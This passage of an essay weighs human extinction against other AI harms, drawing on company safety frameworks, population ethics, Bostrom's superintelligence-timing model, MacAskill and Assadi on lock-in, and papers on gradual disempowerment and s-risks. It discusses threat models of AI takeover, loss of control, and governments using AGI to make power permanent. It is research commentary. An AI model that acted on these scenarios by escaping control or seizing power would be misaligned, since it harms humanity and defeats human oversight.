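| EU AI Act | No number of deaths or sum of money in the definition of systemic risk | Part of the definition of a serious incident, but only for disruption of critical infrastructure |
| EU code of practice | No single threshold | Difficulty of reversal is one of several features that can contribute to a systemic risk |

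OpenAI's thresholds mark where a harm becomes severe enough to need special attention. They do not rank the harms beyond that point, so an accident that killed 5,000 people and the extinction of humanity would both count as severe. The company does have stricter rules for more dangerous abilities. For example, if a model could help an expert create a highly dangerous new biological threat, OpenAI would halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards. Its stated reason is that such a threat could kill millions of people and society would have few defences against it.

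The "or" in "instantaneous or irremediable" makes the criterion much easier to meet than Bostrom's. A harm qualifies if people feel it immediately, even if they could later recover, or if there is no feasible way to remedy it. Even an irremediable harm need not affect humanity's whole future. Still, OpenAI chose to track AI self-improvement as its own category partly because a rapid, hard-to-follow acceleration in AI abilities could be irremediable.

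OpenAI's framework also retains some of the engineering argument. It treats experience with the company's products as an important source of information, but accepts that new kinds of severe harm may require significant safeguards before they first occur. OpenAI has kept the framework alongside the newer legal document and calls the framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

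Definitions of losing control of an AI also differ over permanence. OpenAI's legal document defines loss of control as being unable to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, which could last only an hour. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also requires that there be no clear way to regain control. This is closer to Bostrom's definition, but people might still find a way to regain control later.

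Anthropic relies more openly on the difference between recoverable and irrecoverable harm. Askell and colleagues write that humanity does not have to get everything right in the transition to powerful AI, as long as it avoids mistakes it cannot recover from. Because training is imperfect, any version of Claude might have harmful values without anyone knowing. They therefore want Claude not to undermine human oversight, even when it is confident in its own reasoning, so that people can find and correct such problems before they spread. This resembles the case for keeping options open, although the immediate purpose is to correct errors. Semafor's *Anthropic vows to protect humanity with AI ‘constitution’* (2026) reports that the constitution also forbids Claude to "kill or disempower" humanity, so the rule covers disempowerment, which people would survive, as well as extinction.

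Google DeepMind emphasizes severity. Its Frontier Safety Framework identifies "critical capability levels", at which a model could cause severe harm without extra safeguards. Google DeepMind (2025) described the updated framework as designed to address risks "in proportion to their severity". In April 2026, the company added "tracked capability levels" in some areas.

The EU AI Act defines systemic risk by its effects on the EU market, public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Permanence matters more in the Act's rules on reporting incidents. For high-risk AI systems, the Act requires a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure to be reported within two days, and a death within ten. Death is also permanent, so the shorter deadline presumably reflects how many people a power or water failure could affect.

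None of these thresholds counts the lives of people who might otherwise have been born. Counting them would make a numerical limit almost useless. If California's line of 50 deaths applied to expected deaths and included Sagan's 500 trillion future people, a model with a one-in-ten-trillion chance of causing extinction would reach it, and no test could show that a powerful model was safer than that.

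## The view that extinction is bad only for the people it harms

Companies and governments may leave unborn people out of their thresholds simply because counting them would be impractical. Some philosophers think counting them would also be a mistake, because people who never exist lose nothing if humanity dies out.

This person-affecting view has mixed implications for AI. Some economists and philosophers have counted only people now alive and still concluded that governments should spend far more on preventing an AI catastrophe. Bostrom also counted only these people, but found that they might gain from building superintelligence even at a high risk of extinction.

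### Why an unlived life might be no loss

In *A Fission Problem for Person-Affecting Views*, Thornley imagines someone with $4,500 to give away. The Against Malaria Foundation would use it to save a child, who would live another 70 years. The Nuclear Threat Initiative would use it to raise humanity's chance of surviving this century by one in ten quadrillion (10⁻¹⁶). If survival would lead to 10¹⁷ good lives, the second gift adds ten lives in expectation, or 700 years, and seems ten times as good. A natural reply is that the child exists and needs help, while almost all of the 700 years would go to people who might never exist.

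Two claims support this reply. The first is that one outcome can be better than another only if it is better for somebody. The second is that existing cannot be better for a person than never existing, because if they had never existed, there would have been nobody for that to be worse for. Together they imply that adding a happy person does not in itself improve the world. In 1973 the philosopher Jan Narveson described this attitude as "in favor of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people". According to Torres, Narveson concluded that nobody has a duty to keep the species going.

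Elizabeth Finneron-Burns (2017), in *What's wrong with human extinction?*, argues from T. M. Scanlon's contractualism, which holds that an act is wrong if principles that nobody could reasonably reject would forbid it. People can reject a principle only because of what it would do to individuals. Finneron-Burns considers four reasons why extinction might be wrong: it would prevent millions of births, end civilisation and rational life, cause existing people pain or death, and traumatise them. She accepts only the last two. She rejects the first because a person who is never created bears no burden, and so has no complaint against a principle that allowed others not to create them.

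On Torres's equivalence view, too, extinction stops getting worse once everyone is dead, because nobody is left to suffer from humanity's absence. But by then it is extremely bad, and Torres thinks people struggle to grasp how bad. For example, a fourth murder after three feels much worse than one more death in a war that has already killed nearly two million people, although each is a single death.

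Extinction could also cause suffering that other disasters do not, because people who saw it coming could not take comfort in the thought that humanity would survive. Even on a person-affecting view, such an extinction might therefore be somewhat worse than a disaster that left a few survivors. An AI that killed everyone instantly would not cause that distress, but if death harms the person who dies, it would still harm eight billion people.

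### What person-affecting views struggle to explain

Suppose we can create either Healthy, whose well-being would be 100, or Unhealthy, whose life would be barely worth living, with a well-being of 1. They are different people, so whichever one we create could not have had a better life. Some person-affecting views therefore allow us to create either, but most people think we should create Healthy. Parfit called this the non-identity problem.

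The problem matters for large policies because they affect who meets whom and which children are born. A few generations after a decision about AI, everyone alive might be someone who would not have existed had the decision been different. If the decision left them with poor lives that were still worth living, it would be worse for none of them. "Wide" person-affecting views avoid this result by treating Healthy and Unhealthy as counterparts and requiring us to choose the better life. But Thornley notes that this requirement is hard to reconcile with the principle that a better outcome must be better for somebody.

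Another of Thornley's examples is closer to extinction. Everyone now alive will have a wonderful life whatever happens, but there will be no later generations unless one person accepts the small pain of scratching a finger. On stricter person-affecting views, that person should not scratch the finger. On milder views, they may scratch it but don't have to, however many wonderful lives would follow. Nobody dies early in this example, so someone who thinks the scratch is obviously worthwhile must care about something besides the harm extinction does to the people alive when it happens.

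*On the Wrongness of Human Extinction* (Beard and Kaczmarek 2019) argues that contractualists could count future people. It draws on Parfit's suggestion, in his last paper, that existence can be good for a person without being better for them than non-existence. If so, not creating possible people denies them a benefit, though it imposes no burden on them. Finneron-Burns worries that almost everything would then be wrong, because almost any act prevents somebody from existing. Beard and Kaczmarek reply that the benefit of existing could count for less than benefits to people who would exist anyway.

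If future people count for less than existing people, how much less matters greatly. Sagan's 500 trillion future people amount to 62,500 for each person now alive. If their lives add up, and each counts for more than 1/62,500 of a present life, losing them would outweigh eight billion deaths. We would have to give future people almost no weight, or give existing people absolute priority, to keep them from dominating the comparison. Beard and Kaczmarek accept that a contractualist can consistently give possible people no claims, and deny only that contractualism requires this.

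### The happy child and the miserable child

In a 2024 paper, the philosopher Jeff McMahan tried to explain why extinction would be the worst of all practically possible outcomes. Melinda Roberts responded at an Oxford conference in June 2025. According to her *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition?* (2025), McMahan starts from a case by Jonathan Glover, in which a pill makes everyone alive as well off as possible but leaves them infertile. If it would be bad for everyone to take the pill, the reason cannot be its effect on them. McMahan concludes that the reason must be that people who could have had good lives never will.

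Roberts agrees that possible people matter for their own sake and that a good life would benefit them. But she argues that a loss makes an outcome worse only if the person who suffers it exists in that outcome. On this view, the loss to a child hit by a car counts, but the loss to a child who is never conceived does not, because that child doesn't exist in the outcome where the loss occurs.

McMahan argues that happiness and misery should count in the same way. Most people think it is wrong to create a child whose life would be miserable, and the reason is the child's misery. It seems to follow that a possible child's happiness is a reason to create that child. Roberts's rule allows us to treat the two cases differently, because the miserable child exists in the outcome that contains the misery, but the happy child doesn't exist in the outcome that lacks the happiness. She claims only that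 the rule is credible and that McMahan has not ruled it out.

McMahan's other main argument is about settling a distant planet where most settlers would have good lives but a minority would certainly have terrible ones. If misery counts against settling the planet and happiness does not count in favour, settling it must be wrong. The same reasoning would make painless extinction an improvement, since any long human future will include some terrible lives.

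Roberts replies that settling the planet is permissible because each possible settler has a good chance of a good life. A parent may similarly take a small risk with a child's welfare for a large benefit. But she accepts that an outcome with some miserable settlers is worse than one in which the planet stays empty. This seems to imply that humanity may carry on even though it would have been better if everyone on Earth had painlessly stopped having children, which is a serious objection to neutrality about happy lives.

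McMahan acknowledges that his position also faces a difficulty. If our reason to create happy people is weak, our reason to avoid extinction is weaker than many believe, but if it is strong, people will often have a duty to have children. Weak reasons to create each of trillions of people could still amount to a very strong reason to avoid extinction, but only if such reasons add up across people.

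### If people could split in two

Thornley gives another argument against the idea that future people are "extra" people whose happiness gives us no reason to create them. Suppose surgeons can divide Anna's brain and put each half into a copy of her body. The two resulting people, Lefty and Righty, will both have her memories and character. If the surgeons do nothing, Anna's life will have a well-being of 80. If they operate, she will have a well-being of 70 before the operation, and Lefty and Righty will have 100 each afterwards.

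If Lefty and Righty are extra people, the operation is a mistake, because Anna gets 70 instead of 80. Yet the operation seems good for her. She would have had every reason to want it if Lefty alone had survived, and it is hard to see how Righty's survival makes things worse. Counting each of them as half a person does not solve the problem, because Thornley describes another operation that seems good for Anna but would be a mistake under that approach.

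If the successors of a person who splits do not count as extra people, their happiness counts in full. If all humans reproduced by splitting every 70 years, future people would be successors of people alive today, so their happiness would count too. With 10¹⁷ lives at stake, people today should then accept lives barely worth living to raise humanity's chance of survival by one in ten million. Person-affecting views are attractive partly because they seem to avoid such demands.

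Thornley thinks this conclusion is about as implausible as the same demand on behalf of ordinary future people. A defender of person-affecting views could disagree, because someone who splits in two has a personal stake in what happens to both successors, and nobody has that kind of stake in strangers born a million years from now. The example is a serious problem mainly for people who reject the rivals of person-affecting views because those rivals are so demanding.

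### Valuing humanity's survival without counting future happiness

Some philosophers think extinction would be a special loss even if possible people have no claim to exist. Samuel Scheffler, whom Torres quotes, argues that valuing something normally involves wanting it to last. Extinction would end singing, dancing, friendship, jokes and acts of kindness. Because people alive today already value these things, they can care whether humanity survives them. Scheffler also expects that if people knew humanity would soon die out, many would become despondent and lose their attachment to much of what makes their lives worthwhile.

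Johann Frick is neutral about adding happy people to the world. Beard and Kaczmarek report that he supports this with an example from the philosopher John Broome. When governments decide whether to make a road safer, they count the people it would save but ignore all the descendants those people would have. Beard and Kaczmarek suggest a different explanation for this, that governments have little idea what the descendants' lives would be like. Frick still thinks it would be wrong to let humanity die out, because of what he calls the "final value of humanity". In his view, the wrong lies in what extinction would mean for humanity as a whole, not in its effect on any individual.

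These arguments support Parfit's judgment that losing everyone is much worse than losing almost everyone. If 1% of people survive, so do humanity and most kinds of things that people value. But on these arguments, the loss from extinction does not grow in proportion to the number of future people. Someone could agree with Frick and rank extinction as worse than every other disaster, yet reject Bostrom's claim that reducing the risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth more than a million lives.

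### What present lives alone can justify

Even without any such extra loss, preventing a disaster that would kill eight billion people is worth a great deal of effort. Shulman and Thornley make this case for democratic governments in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* They propose that governments use ordinary cost-benefit analysis rather than longtermism, the view that effects on the far future matter greatly, or most, in today's most important decisions. They think governments cannot base policy on longtermism because many voters do not share it and it could require extreme sacrifices for tiny reductions in risk.

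They consider catastrophes that would kill at least five billion people, and start from Ord's estimates for the next 100 years: a 10% risk from AI, 3% from engineered pandemics and 5% from nuclear war. Together, these give a risk of about 17% per century, or about 1.85% per decade if the risk is the same in every decade. With a world population of up to nine billion, such a catastrophe would kill at least five ninths of all people, so a person's chance of dying in one is at least about 1% per decade. That is about ten times an American's risk of dying in a car accident over the same period.

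Shulman and Thornley conclude that governments should do much more to prevent catastrophes even if future generations do not matter. They also argue that this would reduce existential risk by almost as much as a strongly longtermist policy. Refuges designed to help civilisation recover are an exception, because they would do little for most people now alive. Shulman and Thornley think governments should fund these refuges only as far as citizens are willing to pay for them for the sake of the future.

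*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025) considers only AI. American policymakers value preventing a death at about $10 million, so removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's economic output per head. For comparison, the United States gave up about 4% of a year's output during the Covid-19 pandemic, when the disease's mortality rate was about 0.3%.

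How much a country should spend depends on how far the money would reduce the risk. In his main scenario, Jones assumes a 1% risk of extinction, half of which no amount of spending can remove. He also assumes that spending a full year's output would eliminate half of the rest. The best policy is then to spend 15.8% of output each year for ten years, or 8.3% if the initial risk is 0.5%. Across many simulations with different assumptions, the best level of spending averages more than 8% of output, and it is at least 1% in most of them. Jones finds little reason to spend anything when the risk is low and spending does little to reduce it.

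Jones's formula implies that the ten years of spending in the main scenario would lower the risk only from 1% to about 0.67%. Even this expensive improvement is worthwhile because present lives are valued so highly. But nobody knows how much a given sum would reduce the risk, and the economist Danial Lashkari, in a *Discussion* of the paper, notes "huge uncertainty" about its parameters. The estimates are good evidence that spending can be justified without counting future people, but much weaker evidence for any particular budget.

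If extinction is bad only for the people it harms, it still ranks near the top of AI harms, but a 1% chance of killing everyone is only as bad as a 2% chance of killing half.

### When existing people might gain from taking the risk

Shulman and Thornley's argument and Jones's estimates concern the value of reducing danger. A person-affecting view also has to count the benefits AI could bring to people now alive. In an earlier model, Jones found that large risks can be worth taking if AI lowers death rates. Houlden (2024) extends that model in *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'* and shows that the case for accepting high risks is weaker if people can pause to make AI safer, or if the economy can grow without advanced AI.

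In his 2026 paper on timing, Bostrom compares superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, because everyone alive will eventually die without it. He assumes that people now have an average of 40 years left. If superintelligence goes well, medicine might keep everyone's risk of death as low as that of a healthy 20-year-old, which would give a life expectancy of about 1,400 years.

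Let x be the probability that superintelligence kills everyone at once. Launching it immediately, instead of never, raises life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40.

Dividing both sides by 1,400 gives 1 − x > 0.029, so x must be below about 97%. This threshold depends heavily on the assumption of very long lives. If people gained only 20 years, for a total of 60, the condition becomes (1 − x) × 60 > 40, and x must be below about 33%.

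Of course, people could also launch superintelligence later, after more safety research. Bostrom assumes that research removes a fixed share of the remaining risk each year, while one person in 40 dies from other causes. In his basic model, the best time to launch is when the remaining risk has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r),

where m₀ is the present yearly death rate (1/40), m₁ is the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400), and r is the rate at which research reduces the risk. The table applies this formula to an initial risk of 50%.

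| Share of remaining risk that research removes each year | Best delay | Risk of extinction at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | 50% |
| 5% | 8.8 years | 32% |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 19% |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3% |
| 90% | 1.7 years | 1% |

The delay is longest when research makes moderate progress, because waiting achieves little if progress is very slow and the work is soon done if it is very fast. In the second row, another year of research after the launch date would cut the risk by 1.6 percentage points. But 2.5% of people would die during that year, and about two thirds of them would have survived the launch, so waiting would no longer help.

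A longtermist would wait far longer, since Bostrom's 2003 argument can justify a delay of millions of years if it lowers the risk by one percentage point.

### How discounting and other assumptions change the result

Most of the 1,400 years are far in the future, so discounting makes them count for much less. With the same death rates and a 3% yearly discount rate, the threshold for launching now instead of never falls from 97% to about 44%. But life after superintelligence might be better, and that benefit would begin immediately. If life were twice as good, the threshold would rise to about 72%. Bostrom finds that when the improvement is large enough, discounting becomes a reason to launch earlier, because people are impatient for the better life.

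He also allows for extra years becoming less valuable as a life gets longer. Few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining years and dying immediately. This declining value favours longer delays, but does not radically change the results.

Bostrom's more detailed model distinguishes the time before anyone can build superintelligence from the time after. He expects safety research to go fastest just after the system exists, when researchers can study it and use it in their work. In many versions of the model, the best policy is therefore to move quickly until then and pause for months or a few years before full deployment. Testing the system can work better than fixing a launch date in advance, because developers can launch sooner if it passes and wait if it fails.

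The best launch date also differs from person to person. People who are old, ill or poor have less to lose and less time to wait, so giving priority to the worst off favours an earlier launch. If doctors found a way to slow ageing without superintelligence, fewer people would die during the wait, and a delay of decades could make sense.

Bostrom says that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. It leaves out future generations, which he intends to consider in later work, and stranger questions such as the moral status of digital minds. No one can simply choose a date either, and a badly designed pause might move development into secret or military projects, or become a permanent ban.

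### A 97% chance of killing everyone, or the certain killing of 97%

In a footnote, Bostrom lets x stand for the expected share of people who die, instead of the probability that everyone does. Under the simple model, a 97% chance that superintelligence kills all eight billion people is then equivalent to a certainty that it kills 97% of them and gives the remaining 240 million very long lives. Life expectancy is 42 years in both cases, slightly more than the present 40, so the model ranks both above never building superintelligence.

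Anyone who cares even a little about humanity's future has a reason to think the first case is worse than the second, though most people would call the second an atrocity. The gamble in the first case leaves a 3% chance that humanity has any future. The second case is certain to leave survivors, and if their chance of rebuilding is above 3%, it preserves more of the future in expectation. This is Parfit's distinction between losing everyone and losing almost everyone, and it makes no difference in a model that counts only the years existing people can expect to live.

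The two cases might differ in other ways. Deliberately killing 97% of people seems worse than exposing everyone to the same danger, and it leaves the survivors and the victims with extremely unequal lives. The simple model also measures only life expectancy, so a risk that passes its test may still be morally unacceptable. But none of this gives any weight to humanity's survival. An equivalence theorist would say it should have none, so the objection is to the person-affecting view itself.

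In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström objects to the paper's focus on existing people for a different reason. He points out that Bostrom's earlier work helped found longtermism, and thinks the paper's stated limits let Bostrom avoid responsibility for reckless conclusions. He is especially alarmed that the paper sometimes recommends an immediate launch at a 95% risk of extinction. In the basic model, that happens only if safety research removes less than a tenth of a percent of the risk each year. Häggström also gives Bostrom too little credit for explicitly refusing to draw policy conclusions, although the paper does offer "swift to harbor, slow to berth" as a possible practical lesson.

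Häggström's point about preferences is harder to answer. He exists now, and he cares about future generations. If what existing people want matters, their wish for humanity to continue should count even on a person-affecting view. Scheffler's argument suggests that this wish is an ordinary part of valuing anything. Bostrom considers people who care about their relatives, and suggests that the old wanting more time for the young roughly cancels out the young wanting faster progress for the old, but all of these people are already alive.

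Häggström also argues that nobody should build superintelligence without the informed consent of a solid majority of the world's population, and notes that Bostrom does not mention consent. A contractualist might require more than majority consent, because a healthy 20-year-old might reasonably reject any principle that allowed a launch with a 32% chance of killing them immediately, even if it raised average life expectancy.

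## The view that other permanent outcomes matter as much as extinction

Even people who value future generations as much as the present one disagree about whether preventing extinction should come first. If humanity survives but its laws, values or distribution of power become permanent, a flaw in them could make life worse for as long as civilisation lasts. Preventing such a flaw might matter as much as reducing the risk of extinction.

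William MacAskill and Guive Assadi defend this view in *Beyond Existential Risk*, an essay that the research organisation Forethought published in January 2026. They accept longtermism but reject maxipok, Bostrom's rule that we should focus on making an existential catastrophe less likely.

### A world government that saves humanity at a cost

MacAskill and Assadi imagine a time when small terrorist groups can make biological weapons capable of killing everyone, which creates a 1% risk of extinction this century. A strong world government would eliminate this risk. It would also permanently reduce cultural and moral diversity and give the authorities more control over citizens, which would make civilisation 5% less valuable at every future time.

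Suppose extinction has a value of 0 and survival without a world government has a value of 1. A world government would raise the chance of survival from 99% to 100% but lower the value of survival to 0.95. The expected value of the future is then 0.99 × 1 = 0.99 without the government and 1 × 0.95 = 0.95 with it. Under maxipok, the government is the better choice because it removes the risk of extinction, even though the expected value is lower.

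To show what the rule leaves out, MacAskill and Assadi split the impact of an action, x, into two parts. They compare it with a baseline, b, in which people simply waste the time or money they could have spent on x. The impact is

(Px − Pb)Kb + Px(Kx − Kb).

- Px is the probability of avoiding an existential catastrophe if people take the action, and Pb is the probability under the baseline.
- Kx is the average value of the futures without an existential catastrophe if people take the action, and Kb is the average value of such futures under the baseline.

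The first part, existential impact, is the gain from making a catastrophe less likely. The second, trajectory impact, is the gain from improving the futures in which no catastrophe happens. The world government has an existential impact of (1 − 0.99) × 1 = 0.01 and a trajectory impact of 1 × (0.95 − 1) = −0.05, so its overall impact is −0.04.

The result depends on the size of the risk. If terrorists had a 5% chance of killing everyone, the two options would have the same expected value, and at 10% the world government would raise it from 0.90 to 0.95. Someone who puts the risk of extinction from AI at 10% could therefore reject maxipok and still accept a permanent 5% loss to remove that risk.

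Trajectory impact could be large if surviving civilisations usually fall far short of what is possible. Suppose, with invented numbers, that humanity has an 80% chance of avoiding an existential catastrophe but would then achieve only 10% of the best possible value. Removing all existential risk would raise the expected value from 8% to 10% of the best possible. Leaving the risk unchanged but raising the value achieved after survival from 10% to 12.5% would do as much good.

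### Whether the future is all or nothing

Maxipok would be a safe guide if nearly all possible futures were either almost worthless or almost as good as possible, whatever people did. MacAskill and Assadi call this premise Dichotomy.

The disagreement goes back to 2013, when Nick Beckstead proposed an adjustment to the astronomical waste argument, which he thought supported any lasting improvement in the course of the future, not just a lower risk of existential catastrophe. Bostrom replied that many such changes already fall under existential risk. He accepted that the concept is less useful if likely futures vary continuously in quality, but suggested that many sufficiently good civilisations would approach the best possible course over time.

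This idea of convergence is the first of three defences of Dichotomy that MacAskill and Assadi consider. For example, a society good enough to achieve 1% of the possible value might go on to achieve 90%. They object that an immortal dictator could learn what is morally valuable and not care, or could deliberately avoid learning it.

A subtler version of the defence is that once people have everything they want for themselves, even a weak desire to do good might determine how they spend the rest. But some selfish desires have no natural limit. MacAskill and Assadi suggest that people might collect cosmic resources as others collect stamps. People with sincere moral aims could also be mistaken about what is good, and spend a galaxy's resources building endless temples to their favoured god.

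The second defence is that there is a limit to how good the future can be. MacAskill and Assadi consider a future in which a hundred billion people at a time live free and happy lives, with hardly any suffering and an unspoiled Earth. Their own intuition is that a guarantee of this future should not be given up for a 0.1% chance of a better one and a 99.9% chance of painless extinction, however good the better one would be. If most surviving civilisations would come close to the limit, survival is nearly all that matters. But this requires a limit low enough for most of them to come close to it, and high enough that today's world is not close already.

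Bad futures create a more serious problem for this defence, because suffering seems to have no such limit. MacAskill and Assadi imagine a future in which the whole solar system supports beings in excruciating pain. A new technology would either make this hell ten times larger or bring civilisation to a painless end before it began. If ten times as much suffering is ten times as bad, using the technology is better only if the chance of a painless end is above 90%. (The essay gives the condition as a chance below 10%, apparently because it swaps the two probabilities.)

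If badness has no limit and goodness does, bad futures could differ enormously in value, so Dichotomy is false. Humanity's survival could also be worse, on average, than extinction. MacAskill and Assadi estimate that about 10²² star systems are within reach. If a happy population in one solar system is already close to the limit of goodness, filling every system with suffering could be more than 10²² times as bad as the best future is good. Even a tiny chance of that outcome would then outweigh all the good futures.

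The third defence is that the best use of resources may be vastly better than almost any other. MacAskill and Assadi call the hypothetical product of that use "valorium". If valorium were thousands of times more valuable than anything else people were likely to make, a civilisation that didn't make it would be almost worthless by comparison.

Evidence from human experience is mixed. In one survey, more than half the respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense. But sensations of light, sound and weight grow much more slowly than their physical causes, and pleasure may do the same. MacAskill and Assadi remain undecided, which seems right, since today's human brains are weak evidence about the best possible experiences.

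### Divided resources and uncertainty

MacAskill and Assadi also raise two more general objections. First, different groups may share the resources of space. If one group uses 30% of the stars to make valorium and the other groups make things of little value, the future achieves about 30% of its potential. That share could be anything from zero to 100%, and people might be able to influence it.

This objection is strongest if a few large groups control space. If a vast number of groups chose independently, their good and bad choices might average out to about the same total value in every future where humanity survives, and survival would again be the main thing people could affect.

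The second objection is that nobody knows whether societies converge, whether value has a limit or how good the best futures could be. Someone who gives some weight to both an all-or-nothing theory and a theory with many intermediate futures should assign a substantial probability to intermediate futures.

A defender of maxipok could say that the all-or-nothing theory should still guide decisions, because far more is at stake if it is true. MacAskill and Assadi answer that the same reasoning would give even more influence to wilder theories, on which the best use of resources is a hundred thousand or ten billion times better than other uses. They acknowledge that philosophers have no agreed way to compare value across moral theories. Uncertainty is therefore a good reason not to rely on Dichotomy, but it does not show how much weight intermediate futures deserve.

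### Whether lasting losses already count as existential catastrophes

In *All of Owen Cotton-Barratt's Comments + Replies*, Cotton-Barratt thinks maxipok can rely on a weaker premise than Dichotomy. In his view, most things that could become permanent and predictably make the future worse would leave it less than 10% as good as it would have been without them. These outcomes would count as existential catastrophes, so someone following maxipok would already be trying to prevent them.

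Cotton-Barratt says "most" because he accepts some exceptions, such as an even split of the universe between a civilisation that uses it well and one that does not. The world government is another exception, since the future keeps 95% of its value. His reply is convincing for a permanent tyranny, which might destroy nearly all of that value. It is less convincing for laws about digital minds or the ownership of distant stars, where a mistake could destroy almost none of it or almost all of it. Neither side has estimated how common the intermediate cases are.

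Cotton-Barratt also points out that maxipok is a rule of thumb, so critics have to offer a rule that works better in practice, not just a case where maxipok fails. MacAskill and Assadi propose working on "grand challenges", events around which people's decisions could change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1%. They suggest requiring governments to renew major treaties periodically, temporarily banning claims to resources in space, and preventing any one country or company from dominating the institutions that govern advanced AI.

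Several of these measures would also preserve the option value of survival. But it would be very hard to tell whether a treaty clause changed the value of the whole future by 0.1%, whereas Maxipok at least focuses on disasters that people can recognise.

It may also be easier to find allies for preventing extinction. A participant in the *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests* (2025) said so, but added that this would make work on humanity's future values more neglected. MacAskill agreed with this framing. Extra effort can achieve more on a neglected problem, so having more allies does not by itself show that the next person should work on preventing extinction.

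### How AI could make a social order permanent

A defender of Maxipok could also argue that empires, laws and religions have always changed, so perhaps only extinction has effects that last for millions of years. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill replies that advanced AI could remove many of the causes of past change, such as rulers' deaths, their inability to choose the next generation's values, rebellions, foreign rivals and unexpected inventions.

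He describes how a dominant power could use artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI roughly as capable as people across almost all intellectual work, to enforce a constitution indefinitely:

1. The government trains an AGI to understand the constitution and to have its enforcement as a goal.
2. It gives the AGI enough control over police and military robots to stop anyone from breaking the rules or building rival forces.
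3. It stores copies of the AGI in several places, so that no single accident or attack can destroy them all.
4. As the working AGI learns and changes, the government restarts the original to check that the newer version still has the same goals.

MacAskill compares the last step to asking the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton what the US Constitution means instead of relying on the Supreme Court. Countries could enforce treaties in a similar way if they could verify what each other's AI systems would do.

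Other technologies could have similar effects. A dictator might live indefinitely as a digital mind and fill the government with copies of that mind. A regime might design its citizens to support it, and then would not need to spy on them. People with power might be able to change such a society but never want to, and MacAskill thinks this should count as lock-in too.

A regime would not need all this technology at the start. If its leaders could be fairly sure of staying in power for 10 years, they might use that time to secure another 20, and then another 40. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity".

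The plan depends on giving an AGI the intended goal, and current alignment methods are unreliable. Restarting the original AGI would show whether the goal had changed, but not whether it was right to begin with. The original might also misjudge situations its makers did not imagine. These problems make it less likely that a government would get the constitution it wanted, but an AGI could preserve a mistaken goal as firmly as the intended one.

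Settling space could make an outcome permanent without a world government. Star systems are so far apart that each might be easy to defend even against a much stronger attacker. Whoever claimed them first, or bought them at an auction, could then keep them indefinitely. On Earth, inventions have repeatedly overcome defences such as castles and trenches, so borders in space would be permanent only if defence were still easier than attack once all major technologies had been invented.

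MacAskill and Assadi think lock-in this century is at least as likely as extinction. Their judgment concerns technologies that do not yet exist, but it still undermines the claim that only extinction could have permanent effects.

### Losing influence without an AI takeover

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could permanently lose control of their future even if no AI system tried to seize power. It argues that economies, governments and cultures mostly serve people because they depend on people. About 60% of US economic output goes to labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of output. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, any of whom can refuse to cooperate.

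If AI could do this work better and more cheaply, competition would push companies and governments to replace people, because those that refused would fall behind. AI systems could change culture in the same way by producing more of what people read and watch and by becoming their companions.

Kulveit and colleagues think that attempts to solve the problem in one area could make it worse in another. Suppose a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income. People can still buy what they need, but they now depend on the government's payments, and the government no longer depends on their taxes. States funded mainly by oil already tend to be less responsive to their citizens for this reason.

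Disempowerment could be mild or severe. In "relative disempowerment", people stay rich, perhaps richer than today, but control a shrinking share of the economy and have little say in how society develops. In "absolute disempowerment", they struggle to meet even basic needs, for example because AI systems outcompete them for land and energy. Absolute disempowerment could end in extinction, but even relative disempowerment, which might kill nobody, could be permanent, because strikes and protests have much less force when nobody needs the people taking part.

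Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that scenarios like this include the feedback that makes the problem worse but omit the feedback that would slow it down. People interpret what is happening to them, organise and fight back, so a smooth decline without serious opposition is unlikely. The expectation of very advanced AI might cause a major social conflict before the technology arrives.

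Kulveit and colleagues consider resistance, but they expect companies that profit from replacing people to spend their growing wealth on influencing politics and public opinion. Jedlička gives good reasons to doubt a smooth decline, but opposition could still fail. Opposition is most likely to succeed while economies and armies still depend on people.

It would also be hard to tell when the loss had become permanent because, as Sienicki and Sienicki note, people routinely delegate decisions while keeping the power to change the goals and rules.

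*Who's in Charge?* (2026) studies a smaller kind of disempowerment in real use of AI systems, in which an assistant leaves someone with a distorted picture of reality or value judgments that are not really their own. Its findings could provide an early warning, but they concern individual users, who may recover. They cannot show whether humans are permanently losing control of whole institutions.

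### Futures worse than extinction

A permanent future could contain so much suffering that extinction would have been better. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes suffering risks, or s-risks, as risks of suffering that could vastly exceed all the suffering in human history. For example, a future civilisation might force trillions of digital minds to work in terrible conditions, though this would be an s-risk only if those minds could feel.

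A calculation shows why some people rank s-risks above extinction. Suppose that a good future is worth 1, extinction is worth 0 and a future of vast suffering is worth −100. Moving one percentage point of probability from extinction to the good future raises expected value by 0.01, while moving one from vast suffering to extinction raises it by 1. With these values, reducing s-risks is the better use of effort unless a percentage point of s-risk is more than 100 times as hard to remove as a percentage point of extinction risk.

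Maxipok gives no reason to prefer extinction to vast suffering, because both are existential catastrophes and so neither is an okay outcome. MacAskill and Assadi's formula has a similar limitation because it gives every existential catastrophe the same value. Under the formula, an action that made a catastrophe less terrible would have no existential impact and no trajectory impact.

MacAskill worries that people who seek absolute power are more likely than others to be sadistic or psychopathic, and that a dictator might torture enemies for entertainment. Nobody can yet reliably estimate the probability of such a future. Whether extinction should rank above other AI harms depends heavily on that probability and on how much worse than extinction such a future would be.

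### Whether AI successors would preserve the future

As Barnett points out, an AI that killed everyone might build its own civilisation. If that civilisation had a fraction s of the value of a human one, the fraction of future value lost would be 1 − s.

If the AI's machines felt nothing and had no other value, s would be zero and all of the future's value would be lost. If s were 0.9, only a tenth would be lost, although the AI would still have killed eight billion people. If the machines lived in misery, s would be negative, and an empty universe would have been better.

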